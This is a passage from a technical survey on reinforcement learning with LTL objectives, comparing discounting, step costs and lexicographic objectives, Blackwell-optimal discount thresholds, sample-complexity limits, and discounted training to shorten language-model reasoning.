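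Discounting can also reward vacuous satisfaction of G(request → F grant), because the learner earns a reward at every step with no request pending. Suppose a robot at a service desk gets a request every ten steps and needs three steps to serve it. With plain discounting and γ = 0.99, the value of serving these requests is about 0.71. If the robot could stay away from the desk, so that nobody could make a request, the value would be 1. Both policies satisfy the formula with certainty, but the learner prefers staying away.

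### When speed outweighs the chance of success

So far, discounting has only decided between policies that satisfy the formula equally often. It can also favour a policy that satisfies it less often. Jackermeier and Abate show this with a small example adapted from Voloshin and colleagues. The learner chooses between two actions:

- Action a always leads to a loop that passes an accepting state every second step.
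- Action b leads to an accepting state that the learner occupies at every step, but with probability 0.01 it leads to a dead end instead.

Action a satisfies the formula with probability 1 and action b with probability 0.99. Under plain discounting, measured from the point where the loops begin, their values are

J(a) = 1/(1 − γ²) and J(b) = 0.99/(1 − γ).

Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), action b has the higher value whenever 0.99(1 + γ) > 1, that is, for every γ above about 0.0101. At γ = 0.99, J(a) is about 50 and J(b) is 99. The learner takes a 1% risk of failure to collect rewards almost twice as fast.

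A higher discount factor makes this mistake worse. As γ approaches 1, the normalized values approach the average reward per step, which is 0.5 for a and 0.99 for b. Hahn and colleagues made the same point in 2018 with an example where average reward favours a risky action whenever its chance of success is above one half.

Voloshin and colleagues let the risky action succeed with probability α. They write that, for any α between 1/2 and 1, the learner takes the risk whatever the discount factor γ. Their own formula gives a slightly weaker result, that the learner takes the risk only if γ > 1/α − 1. If α is 0.6, for example, γ must be above 2/3. This makes little difference in practice, since designers usually choose discount factors close to 1.

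Eventual discounting ranks the actions correctly, with a worth 1 and b worth 0.99 after normalization. Using two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.9999, also ranks them correctly, but narrowly, with a worth 0.9902 and b worth 0.9900. If b's risk of failure were 0.5% instead of 1%, b would be worth 0.995 and would rank above a, so γ would have to be closer to 1 to keep the order correct.

Recurring risks can lead to an even worse choice. Suppose the warehouse aisles become one-way, so the robot can only shuttle or complete the whole tour. Suppose also that each visit to the dock carries a 5% chance that its door jams and traps the robot for good. A robot that keeps shuttling gets trapped after 20 trips on average, so its satisfaction probability is 0, while the tour's is still 1. With plain discounting and γ = 0.99, the shuttle is still worth more than the tour (0.145 versus 0.105), because the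 early visits to the panel outweigh the certain failure later.

In this case a higher discount factor helps, because the time after the robot gets trapped counts for more. The tour becomes better once the risk per visit is above 1 − γ^8, which is 7.7% for γ = 0.99 but 0.08% for γ = 0.9999. The same formula holds with two discount factors if γ is the factor for non-accepting states. Under eventual discounting, the tour is better however small the risk is.

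### Why DeepLTL discounts every step

Jackermeier and Abate built DeepLTL, a system that trains one policy to follow many different LTL formulas, including ones it has not seen in training. They know that plain discounting can favour a riskier policy, but they still choose it as their objective:

maximize E[ Σ γ^t · 1(q_t is accepting) ], averaged over a distribution of formulas.

For F a, eventual discounting gives the same return to every policy that eventually reaches a, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. Jackermeier and Abate chose their objective for efficiency, arguing that users often prefer the faster policy even if it is slightly less likely to succeed. For simple formulas such as F a, their objective also matches discounted LTL, a logic that gives later satisfaction a lower score.

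For F a, the discounted objective trades reliability for speed. A policy that reaches a at step T with probability p has a normalized value of p · γ^T. At γ = 0.99, saving one step therefore makes up for a 1% relative loss in the probability of success, and saving ten steps makes up for a loss of almost 10%. The rate depends on γ and on how finely the designer divides time into steps, neither of which appears in the formula F a.

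DeepLTL's objective does not guarantee that the best policy under it also has the highest satisfaction probability. Jackermeier and Abate expect this policy's probability to remain high in general. They also describe how to adapt the system to eventual discounting, by marking which automaton transitions are accepting and training on formulas drawn from a known distribution, but leave the experiments for later work.

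Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, writes that earlier schemes with guarantees are impractical because it is unclear how to choose their key parameters and they need too much training data. Kazemi and colleagues use average rewards instead of discounting, and report better results than competing discounted methods for absolute liveness formulas such as GF check.

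The preference for speed also affects how DeepLTL chooses between ways of satisfying a formula. During training, the policy practises sequences of conditions to reach and avoid. It gets a discounted reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for breaking one of its conditions. When it receives a new formula, the system lists the sequences that would satisfy it and follows the one with the highest estimated value, which reflects risk as well as speed. In one of the paper's examples, the robot must reach a green or a yellow region without touching a blue one, and it should head for yellow because that route is safer. When two routes are equally safe, the system will tend to choose the quicker one.

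DeepLTL had or tied for the highest success rate on all 16 tested tasks that a robot can complete in finite time, and it needed the fewest steps on 13. On one letter-collecting task, it succeeded every time and took 9.7 steps on average, while the two earlier systems succeeded in 94% and 75% of attempts and took 15.3 and 29.5 steps. A learner with plain discounting can therefore be both fast and reliable. The comparison did not include DeepLTL with eventual discounting, so we can't tell from it how much plain discounting reduced reliability.

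For formulas such as GF blue ∧ GF green, which the robot must keep satisfying forever, the paper reports the average number of accepting visits per episode. On one of these tasks, DeepLTL made 17.8 visits, against 6.7 for the only earlier system that could handle such formulas. This measure makes sense if the designer wants the robot to complete as many rounds as possible. By this measure, the shuttle would score 50 visits to the panel in 100 steps, and the tour would score 10.

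## How close to one the discount factor must be

In the previous section, a higher discount factor γ made the warehouse robot avoid a dock door that would eventually trap it, but it also made another learner keep accepting a 1% risk of failure. When a task instead gives a single yes-or-no reward at its end, a learner with any γ close enough to 1 maximizes its probability of success and uses speed only to choose between equally successful policies. How close γ must be depends on the environment, and a learner usually cannot work this out in advance.

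### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it has the highest discounted return for every discount factor γ above some threshold below 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline the reason. The return of a policy that depends only on the state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between two such returns. Unless this difference is always zero, it is zero at only finitely many discount factors. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies of this kind, their ranking stops changing above some discount factor below 1.

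The range from 0 to 1 therefore splits into finitely many intervals, and the set of optimal policies stays the same within each one. Feinberg and He (2026) restate this as a well-known fact in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. On the last interval, the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. Grand-Clément and Petrik call the start of this interval the Blackwell discount factor.

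A policy that is best at two discount factors need not be best between them. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, one action has a return of 1 and another has a return of 6γ − 8γ². The second is better when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5, and worse outside that range. They also prove that the ranking of two policies can reverse as many times as we like, at discount factors we choose. A designer who gets the same policy at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 may therefore still not have a Blackwell-optimal one.

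Blackwell-optimal policies also have the highest average reward per step. This helps only if the rewards match the designer's aim. If the warehouse robot receives a reward of 1 each time it arrives at the panel, no discount factor would make it tour the aisles.

### One reward at the end

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, H, and give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The main case is a language model answering a mathematics question. Each token the model writes is a step, and a program checks the final answer.

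A successful run that ends at step τ has a discounted reward of γ^(τ−1). If 1 − γ is small, then

γ^(τ−1) = (1 − (1 − γ))^(τ−1) ≈ 1 − (1 − γ)(τ − 1).

Let p be the policy's probability of success and L the average length of its successful runs. Averaging over those runs and multiplying by p gives the discounted return:

J(γ) ≈ p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

The error is at most (1 − γ)² · (H − 1)(H − 2)/2. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time, always after 101 steps. With γ = 0.999, the approximation gives 0.810 and the exact return is 0.814.

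As γ approaches 1, the term with L goes to zero and p remains, so any difference in success probability eventually outweighs any difference in length. Ayoub and colleagues use this to prove that every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest success probability and, among the policies that share it, the shortest successful runs on average.

The converse can fail because the terms the approximation leaves out can break ties. A policy that always takes three steps has a return of γ². A policy that takes two or four steps with equal probability has the same average length, but its return is (γ + γ³)/2. This is larger by γ(1 − γ)²/2, so discounting slightly favours the policy whose length varies.

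The theorem rules out shortcuts that fail more often than the intended behaviour, but not shortcuts that succeed at least as often. Suppose a delivery robot must deliver a parcel before a deadline, and the designer hopes it will ring the bell first. If ringing takes an extra step and does not make delivery more likely, skipping the bell gives a higher return at every discount factor below 1.

### A worked threshold

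Ayoub and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a learner that can only choose between three policies. With one choice of their probabilities, the policies are:

- The short policy ends at step 2 and succeeds with probability 0.9.
- The steady policy always succeeds, at step 3 with probability 0.8 and at step 4 with probability 0.2.
- The slow policy always succeeds, at step 3 or step 4 with equal probability.

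| Policy | Success probability | Average length of successful runs | Return at γ = 0.90 | Return at γ = 0.95 | Return at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9 | 2 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.9 |
| Steady | 1 | 3.2 | 0.794 | 0.893 | 1 |
| Slow | 1 | 3.5 | 0.770 | 0.880 | 1 |

Without discounting, the steady and slow policies tie, but with any γ between 0 and 1 the steady policy is better. The short policy has a return of 0.9γ and the steady one 0.8γ² + 0.2γ³, so they are equal when 0.8γ + 0.2γ² = 0.9, which gives γ ≈ 0.9155. Below this threshold, the learner chooses the short policy, accepting a 10% chance of failure in order to finish about one step earlier. Above it, the learner chooses the steady policy. The approximation puts the threshold at 0.923, so it is fairly accurate even this far from 1.

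The threshold moves closer to 1 when the reliable policy is slower or its advantage in reliability is smaller. Suppose one policy always succeeds, and another succeeds with probability p but takes k fewer steps. If each policy's number of steps is fixed, the reliable one is better exactly when γ > p^(1/k). The table gives this threshold for several cases.

| Failure rate of the faster policy | 1 step saved | 10 steps saved | 100 steps saved |
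|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9895 | 0.9989 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.9990 | 0.99990 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.99990 | 0.999990 |

### Shorter reasoning in language models

Ayoub and colleagues tested the prediction by training language models on mathematics problems. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of tokens in the model's reasoning, but did not discount a separate reward for using the right format. They added a KL penalty to keep the model close to a recent copy of itself, because otherwise it can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

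They trained Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct and Llama 3 8B-Instruct and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH. The results are averages over three training runs, each with ten evaluation seeds.

| Test set | Model | Correct, undiscounted | Correct, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
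| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |

Accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points in each case, and responses became 13% to 22% shorter. Accuracy stayed similar partly because of how the researchers chose γ. For each model and dataset, they considered only discount factors that kept training accuracy at least as high as without discounting, and they reported the one that gave the shortest responses. They also generated more answers per question for the discounted models when necessary, so that both versions trained on a similar number of tokens.

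They trained two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B-Instruct, on another collection of problems and tested them on four sets of competition and science questions. Phi-4's responses became 33% to 43% shorter and Qwen's 14% to 22% shorter. Both models became more accurate on three of the sets and slightly less accurate on the fourth. Phi-4's accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, rose from 14.0% to 19.3%, a gain of fewer than two problems per run.

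Another experiment varied the discount factor γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K. Lowering γ reliably shortened the model's responses but could also reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts when γ is below the threshold.

Discounting the whole response instead of only the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

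Ayoub and colleagues recommend training a model without discounting, then searching for the lowest γ that matches its accuracy. The method works because each answer takes a limited number of tokens and a program can check it. The result applies to the problems in the training set. Some discount factor is high enough for every problem in a finite set, but a new problem may need a higher one.

### Bounds on the threshold

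A designer who knows the environment's transition probabilities can use an upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor to choose a safe value without any search. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived such a bound for any finite MDP whose rewards and probabilities are fractions. For the original warehouse, with 11 states and no random moves, the bound guarantees that any γ above about 1 − 10⁻¹⁸⁴ is high enough. The true threshold is 0, because the same policies are optimal for every γ between 0 and 1.

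Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, give a much better one. They state it for the interest rate, (1 − γ)/γ, which shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1. An interest rate is low enough if it is below

1 / (4 · W · M^(n−1) · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋)),

where n is the number of states, W is the largest absolute value of the whole-number rewards, M is the common denominator of all the transition probabilities and C is the binomial coefficient. For the warehouse, this is 1/3,696, so any γ above 0.99973 is high enough.

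The bound becomes far less useful when moves are random. The version with one-way aisles and a 5% chance of a jam at the dock has 12 states and M = 20. The bound then requires an interest rate below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹, although the true threshold is γ ≈ 0.9936. The discount factor it requires is so close to 1 that 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds it to 1.

Some environments need a discount factor γ extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which a learner can either stay put with no penalty or repeatedly attempt, at a penalty, to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. An attempt succeeds only after n − 1 consecutive successful moves, each with probability 1/M. If n is 11, M is 10 and the penalty for each attempt is 1, trying is worthwhile only if γ is within about one ten-billionth of 1. In general, the dependence on M^(n−1) in their bound cannot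 be improved.

Setting γ very close to 1 can greatly increase the number of samples needed. Allamigeon and colleagues note that for some methods this number grows with 1/(1 − γ)³, so going from 0.99 to 0.9999 would multiply it by about a million. Such a γ can also bring back the ties that discounting was meant to break, because a robot that waits once before going to its goal loses only a fraction 1 − γ of its return, which rounding or estimation errors can hide. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that, with finite-precision arithmetic, a discount factor too close to 1 can also miss Blackwell optimality.

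### Risks the learner has not yet seen

The threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer usually does not know. In the warehouse with one-way aisles, the tour ranks above the shuttle once δ, the risk of a jam on each visit to the dock, exceeds 1 − γ^8, so the threshold for γ is (1 − δ)^(1/8). At a 5% risk, the threshold is 0.9936. At a risk of one in a million, it is 0.999999875, and the robot would need about three million trips to the dock for a 95% chance of at least one jam.

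Schemes that ignore the time between accepting visits also have a threshold that depends on δ. Suppose the tour has a 10% risk of failure the first time the robot takes it and is safe afterwards. The tour then satisfies GF check with probability 0.9, and the shuttle satisfies it with probability 0 because the door eventually traps the robot. But under eventual discounting with γ = 0.99 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the shuttle has a normalized value of 0.9999 and the tour about 0.90. The tour ranks above the shuttle only if 1 − γ is less than about 9δ.

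Chang and Bansal point out that the translation into discounted rewards is reliable only when the discount factor is above a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities, which this kind of learner is designed to avoid estimating.

More data does not solve the problem. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) returns to Littman and colleagues' example of a learner that must stay in a good state forever. No finite number of trials can reliably tell the safe action from one with a tiny risk δ of leaving that state, and a policy close to optimal when one action is safe is not close to optimal when the other is. Under discounting, the choice hardly matters when δ is small enough, because the failure usually comes too late to affect the return. Alur and colleagues therefore study learning with a discounted version of LTL that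 Almagor, Boker and Kupferman had proposed.

### Which formulas a learner can master from finite data

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that the difficulty affects almost every LTL formula. They require the learner to find, in any environment, a policy within ε of the best satisfaction probability with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the allowed chance of error. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Such a learner exists if and only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of a run always decide whether it satisfies the formula.

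The formula "a now and at the next step" meets this condition. The formulas F a, G not-b and GF check do not, because no fixed number of steps is enough to determine in every run whether they hold.

The proof uses two environments that differ only in which of two actions leads to the goal. In each, the right action reaches the goal with probability p per step, and the wrong one leads to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise, the learner stays where it is. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be good in both. Until the learner sees one of these moves, it can only guess. It therefore needs at least

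log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05, this is about 230 samples if p is 1% and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every other formula that no fixed number of steps can decide.

They also tested earlier algorithms, including those of the Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt groups. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples each algorithm needed to find a nearly optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply. The Hahn and Bozkurt groups had proved that a good enough setting of their parameters always exists. Yang and colleagues note that this does not contradict the theorem, because the setting depends on the transition probabilities.

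A learner can do better if it knows something about the environment in advance. The most useful fact is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. If they are all at least 1%, for example, a transition that exists has less than a 1% chance of never occurring in 459 tries of the action. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to bound the chance of unseen transitions. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) shows that such a bound lets a learner observe progress toward its goal within a finite number of samples, with high probability. The learner would still have to estimate the transition probabilities to prove that its policy always reaches the goal.

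In the warehouse with one-way aisles, such a bound would also give a safe discount factor. If every nonzero risk is at least 0.1%, the tour has a higher return than the shuttle for any γ above 0.999875 whenever the dock can jam. If the dock cannot jam, the shuttle has the higher return at every discount factor.

### Ties that data cannot confirm

Even a learner that explores everywhere may be unable to tell when it has found a Blackwell-optimal policy. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, give an example with two policies. The first earns an average reward of 2 per step, plus extra reward at the start. The second earns an average of 2 + θ, where θ is unknown and close to 0. The first policy is better if θ is exactly 0, but if θ is even slightly positive, the second is better for γ close enough to 1. No finite amount of noisy data can show that θ is exactly 0.

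The same example shows why the threshold can jump. If the early advantage is worth 1 in total, the second policy becomes better when 1 − γ is below about θ, so the threshold for γ is about 0.999 when θ = 0.001 and approaches 1 as θ shrinks. At θ = 0, the second policy never becomes better, so this threshold no longer exists.

Boone and Tuynman propose a learner that treats nearly equal actions as tied, then compares them by the next criterion, such as early reward. After t steps, its tolerance is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. The probability that it recommends a wrong policy shrinks to 0. However, they prove that a learner can stop in finite time and certify its answer at any chosen confidence level only if exactly one policy satisfies the optimality equations for average reward and early reward.

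The original warehouse does not meet this condition because the loops through d, a1 and a9 tie exactly when each arrival at the panel earns a reward of 1. A learner could settle on one of them but could never rule out that another loop is slightly better.

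## Step costs and secondary objectives

Discounting favours faster policies, often as a side effect of a parameter the designer set for other reasons. A designer can instead state such a preference explicitly, by penalising each step or by ranking the satisfying policies on a second objective, such as energy use.

### A cost for every step

Suppose a learner gets a reward of 1 for satisfying a formula such as F delivered and pays a cost c for every step until the run ends. Its expected return is its probability of success minus c times its average number of steps. A reliable policy always succeeds in 50 steps, while a quick policy succeeds 95% of the time and ends after 10 steps whether or not it succeeds. Their returns are

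reliable: 1 − 50c  
quick: 0.95 − 10c

The quick policy has the higher return when 40c > 0.05, that is, when c > 0.00125. At c = 0.001 the reliable policy returns 0.95 and the quick one 0.94, while at c = 0.002 the reliable policy returns 0.90 and the quick one 0.93. Discounting acts as an implicit step cost with almost the same threshold, favouring the quick policy when 1 − γ is above about 0.00128.

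A step cost is easier to interpret than a discount factor. Setting c to 0.001 means that the designer would accept a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of success to save ten steps. If c is very high, the learner stops attempting the task. For example, a robot that can end the run at once by failing gets a return of 0, which is more than the quick policy earns when c is above 0.095.

The threshold also depends on what happens in failed runs. Suppose a failure leaves the robot stuck until a time limit of 200 steps. The quick policy then takes 19.5 steps on average, and the threshold rises to about 0.0016. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the quick policy averages 59.5 steps, so the reliable policy is better at every step cost.

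The expected conditional distance in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) is the average number of steps to the target, with every run that never reaches it counted as 0. The stochastic shortest path problem instead counts failed runs as infinitely long, so it cannot rank policies in an environment where some risk of failure is unavoidable. Under expected conditional distance, the reliable policy has a distance of 50 and the quick one 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. A policy can therefore shorten its distance by failing more often, so the paper defines the distance of a whole environment as the minimum over the policies with the highest success probability. A learner that aimed for this minimum would choose the fastest of the most reliable policies.

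They also let the user set a limit, ℓ, on the distance. The learner then looks for the policy with the highest success probability within that limit. With ℓ = 20, it could not always use the reliable policy above, but if it could toss a weighted coin at the start, it could use that policy in about 26% of runs and succeed about 96.3% of the time. Given ℓ, the number of samples the learner needs grows only polynomially with ℓ and the size of the environment. This is impossible for this type of task without some such extra information.

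The limit can be very large even in a small environment. In one example, the robot must make three successful moves in a row, each with probability p, and any failure sends it back to the start. With p = 0.1, it needs more than 1,000 steps on average.

All of these methods choose a fast way to reach the goal, which is probably what the designer wants if only success and speed matter. But a delivery robot would still skip the doorbell if ringing it took an extra step, and it could drive away with the parcel afterwards.

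### Tasks that never end

A uniform step cost doesn't change the ranking of policies on tasks such as GF check. If every step costs c, every endless run has an average cost of c per step and a discounted total cost of c/(1 − γ). The step cost therefore lowers every policy's return by the same amount. The shuttle, the tour and the fading visitor all incur the same cost, as does a robot that never returns to the panel.

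The designer therefore has to assign different costs to different actions, or count the cost per visit to the panel instead of per step. If moves to and from the dock cost 1 and moves along the ring cost 2, the shuttle costs 1 per step and the tour 2, so the shuttle is better. Swapping the two costs makes the tour better than the shuttle, but stepping into a1 and straight back then costs exactly as much as the tour, as does the fading visitor, so costs on single moves can rule out the shuttle here but do not single out the tour.

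### Satisfaction first, cost second

If a designer subtracts step costs from the reward for satisfying the formula, high enough costs can outweigh satisfaction. With a lexicographic objective, the learner avoids this by first maximizing the satisfaction probability and then minimizing cost among the policies that reach the maximum. In the example above, it chooses the reliable policy whatever a step costs. It would do so even if the quick policy failed only once in a million runs, which some designers would find too strict.

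Voloshin and colleagues (2022) use the earlier example of the two packet routes to show how badly costs alone can express a task. Suppose a received packet has a recurring cost R and a stolen one S. The route on which a hacker always reads the packet then has an average cost of R, and the route with a risk p of theft has an average cost of pS + (1 − p)R. "Always safe" favours the second route, but with costs alone the designer would have to set S below R to make the learner choose it, so a stolen packet would cost less than a received one. An ordered objective avoids this problem because the route on which the hacker always reads the packet never satisfies the formula.

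Their objective is to

minimize J(π) + λ · g(π) over all policies π in Opt(φ).

The transient cost J is the average total cost before the run settles into a region it never leaves. The long-run cost g is the average cost per step over the endless run. Both averages are over satisfying runs only. The weight λ sets how much the long-run cost matters. Suppose a robot can settle in a nearby region with J = 10 and g = 5 or in a distant one with J = 40 and g = 4. It should choose the nearby region if λ is below 30 and the distant one if λ is above 30. A large enough λ always gives the lowest long-run cost, but Voloshin and colleagues note that the designer may be unable to check how large λ must be.

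Their algorithm assumes a simulator that can try any action in any state, a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, and positive costs. It works on the product MDP in four steps:

1. Sample every action in every state until the algorithm has very probably seen every possible transition, then find the accepting components.
2. In each component, find a policy with a nearly minimal average cost that never leaves the component. Add a small probability η of a random action, so that the policy returns to an accepting state infinitely often.
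3. Give each component a price, λ times its average cost, and find the cheapest route to a component among those with the highest chance of arriving.
4. Join the route to the policy for the component it reaches.

With high probability, the resulting policy is close to the best in both satisfaction and cost.

In one experiment, the learner played a version of Pacman in which it had to eventually collect food and always avoid a ghost. It found a good policy after about 11 samples per state and action, although the theory suggested about 350 just to find the accepting components. The policy collected the food quickly and then stayed close to the ghost without touching it. According to the paper, every policy that avoids the ghost is equally good because the learner got no reward for keeping its distance. A designer worried about errors in the model of the ghost would probably have wanted the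 learner to stay further away.

### Ever rarer visits

As Voloshin and colleagues' two-loop example showed earlier, an ordered objective may have no best policy. One trip around the three-step accepting loop costs 6 more than three steps on the cheap loop, which cost 4 each. If the robot visits the accepting state once every G steps on average, its average cost per step is therefore

4 + 6/G.

A robot that always takes the accepting loop has G = 3 and an average cost of 6 per step. If it chooses between the loops with a fair coin toss, G is 5 and the average cost is 5.2. Voloshin and colleagues give this cost as 5 because they weight the loops equally rather than by the time the robot spends in them. To bring the cost within 0.01 of 4, the robot must average at least 600 steps between visits. Only a policy with unlimited memory, such as the fading visitor, can reach 4 exactly.

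The designer probably wanted regular visits, but minimizing average cost favours infrequent ones. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that, under their policy, the robot that walks between the office and the coffee room may take exponentially long to complete one round. They suggest adding time limits to the formula or using costs that favour quick, repeated visits.

Researchers had met the same difficulty in synthesis, which automatically builds a controller that satisfies a formula however its environment behaves. In *Synthesis from LTL Specifications with Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Bohy, Bruyère and colleagues (2012) describe a server that must eventually grant every request from two clients but never grant both clients at once. Alternating grants between the clients satisfies the formula, but they write that this strategy "may not be the one that we expect", because the designer might want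 to avoid unrequested grants or give client 2 priority.

To give client 2 priority, a designer assigns a cost of 2 to each step that client 2 waits and 1 to each step that client 1 waits. If both clients keep making requests, the optimal server almost always serves client 2 and makes client 1 wait longer and longer, though never forever. Its average cost is 1 per step. A server that can count only up to k does best by serving client 1 after client 1 has waited k steps, at an average cost of 1 + 1/k.

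A designer could guarantee that a best policy exists by allowing only a finite number of loops. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses this kind of restriction for another purpose, to translate formulas into average rewards. Rewarding the learner for staying in an accepting component would also reward policies that fail, such as moving between two aisle cells forever. The paper gives the full average reward only to runs that eventually commit to a simple accepting component, in which each state has one allowed action. Under this restriction, the two-loop robot could only take the three-step loop, at a cost of 6. In the warehouse, the restriction would exclude the fading visitor but allow both the shuttle and the tour.

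### Cost per cycle

Another solution is to divide the total cost by the number of visits instead of the number of steps. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) studies formulas of the form GF p ∧ ψ, where p is a label the designer wants the robot to reach at low cost and ψ is any other LTL requirement. Each visit to p completes a cycle. Among the policies that satisfy the whole formula with probability 1, the paper seeks the one with the lowest long-run average cost per cycle. In its example, a robot repeatedly gathers and uploads data, and p marks the upload locations.

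In the two-loop example, a cycle costs G · (4 + 6/G) = 4G + 6 on average. This is lowest at G = 3, so the best policy always takes the accepting loop, at a cost of 18 per cycle. Ding and colleagues point out that a policy with the lowest cost per step may have an infinite cost per cycle, as the fading visitor does. Their method needs a known model, and the algorithm guarantees an optimal policy only under conditions they describe as heavy. *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Svoreňová, Černá and Belta, 2013) continues this work with the same kind of objective.

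Minimizing cost per cycle yields the lowest-cost way to keep returning to p. This is probably right if the visits themselves are the purpose of the task. In the warehouse, where the visits are only a proxy for a tour, it yields a two-step loop.

Adding GF far, which requires the robot to keep visiting the middle aisle cell a5, does not solve this. The robot can take the full tour once every k visits to the panel and shuttle the rest of the time, averaging 2 + 8/k steps per cycle. This average falls as k grows, so minimizing it makes the tours ever rarer. If the designer measures cycles between visits to a5 instead, the robot can pace between a5 and a neighbouring cell and make its trips to the panel ever rarer.

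The designer could instead use a label that holds at the panel only if the robot has been to a5 since it last visited the panel. Every cycle then takes at least ten steps, and the tour is among the best policies. It ties with walking from a1 to a5 and back, which inspects only 50 aisles per 100 steps, compared with 90 for the tour.

### Maximizing a reward under a constraint

The second objective can also be a reward that the learner maximizes. Shah and colleagues look for the policy with the highest discounted reward among those that maximize satisfaction probability. For example, the formula could describe where a robot must go and which obstacles it must avoid, while the reward could measure energy use or stability.

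Their learner maximizes a single sum, R(π) + λV(π). Here R is the discounted reward and V is the value of the policy under eventual discounting, the scheme that ignores the time between accepting visits. Suppose that V is at least ε lower for every policy outside the set that maximizes V. Then any solution of the combined objective maximizes V first and R second if

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)),

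where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5, λ must be above 200. In practice the designer does not know ε, so Shah and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune.

The theorem does not guarantee that a solution exists. If the robot in the two-loop example incurs discounted costs, it always does better by going around the low-cost loop once more before its first accepting visit, so no policy is best, even with unlimited memory. Shah and colleagues discuss a related case, in which policies get closer and closer to the highest V without reaching it. The objective then favours improvements in V, regardless of their effect on the reward.

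In training, the larger problem was that learners ignored the formula. A learner collects the ordinary reward from the start but must complete a long sequence of actions to reach an accepting state. CyclER addresses this by rewarding progress along accepting cycles of the automaton. After each attempt, it picks the cycle on which the learner got furthest and gives an equal share of the reward for each transition completed. In the earlier patrol example, an attempt that reached only the red and green regions would receive two thirds of the reward.

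One test used this patrol task and added small purple areas that gave extra reward.

| Training method | Average accepting visits | Average extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| CyclER with extra reward | 2.0 | 45.3 |
| CyclER without extra reward | 2.2 | 27.4 |
| Reward only at accepting states, with extra reward | 0.0 | 103.4 |

The learner without CyclER's shaping earned the most extra reward because it stayed where the purple areas were close together instead of completing the task. The CyclER policy followed the expected circular route with small detours to purple areas. With the weight λ set to 100, even the CyclER learner never reached an accepting state and earned 62.7, while with λ = 300 it made 2.0 visits on average and earned 37.2.

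This approach selects the satisfying policy that scores best on the designer's reward, so it finds the intended behaviour only if the reward describes it well. In the warehouse, a designer might reward every step that ends in an aisle, or only the first entry into each aisle since the last visit to the panel. The table compares the long-run averages of these two rewards with that of the number of steps per visit.

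| Policy | Steps per visit to the panel | Steps ending in an aisle, per 100 | First entries into an aisle, per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tour | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Step into a1 and straight back | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Shuttle | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fading visitor | grows without limit | 100 (in the limit) | 0 (in the limit) |

Minimizing the steps per visit selects the two-step loops, rewarding every step in an aisle selects the fading visitor, and rewarding first entries selects the tour. A designer who thinks of rewarding time in the aisles could easily miss the difference between the last two objectives.

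### Ranking several requirements

The second objective can also be another formula. Hahn and colleagues extended their learning method to ordered lists of omega-regular objectives, a class that includes all LTL formulas. The learner maximizes the probability of satisfying the first formula, then chooses among the policies that achieve this maximum to maximize the probability of satisfying the second, and so on. If G not-b comes first and F delivered second, a robot that stands still does as well on the first formula as one that delivers while avoiding b, but worse on the second.

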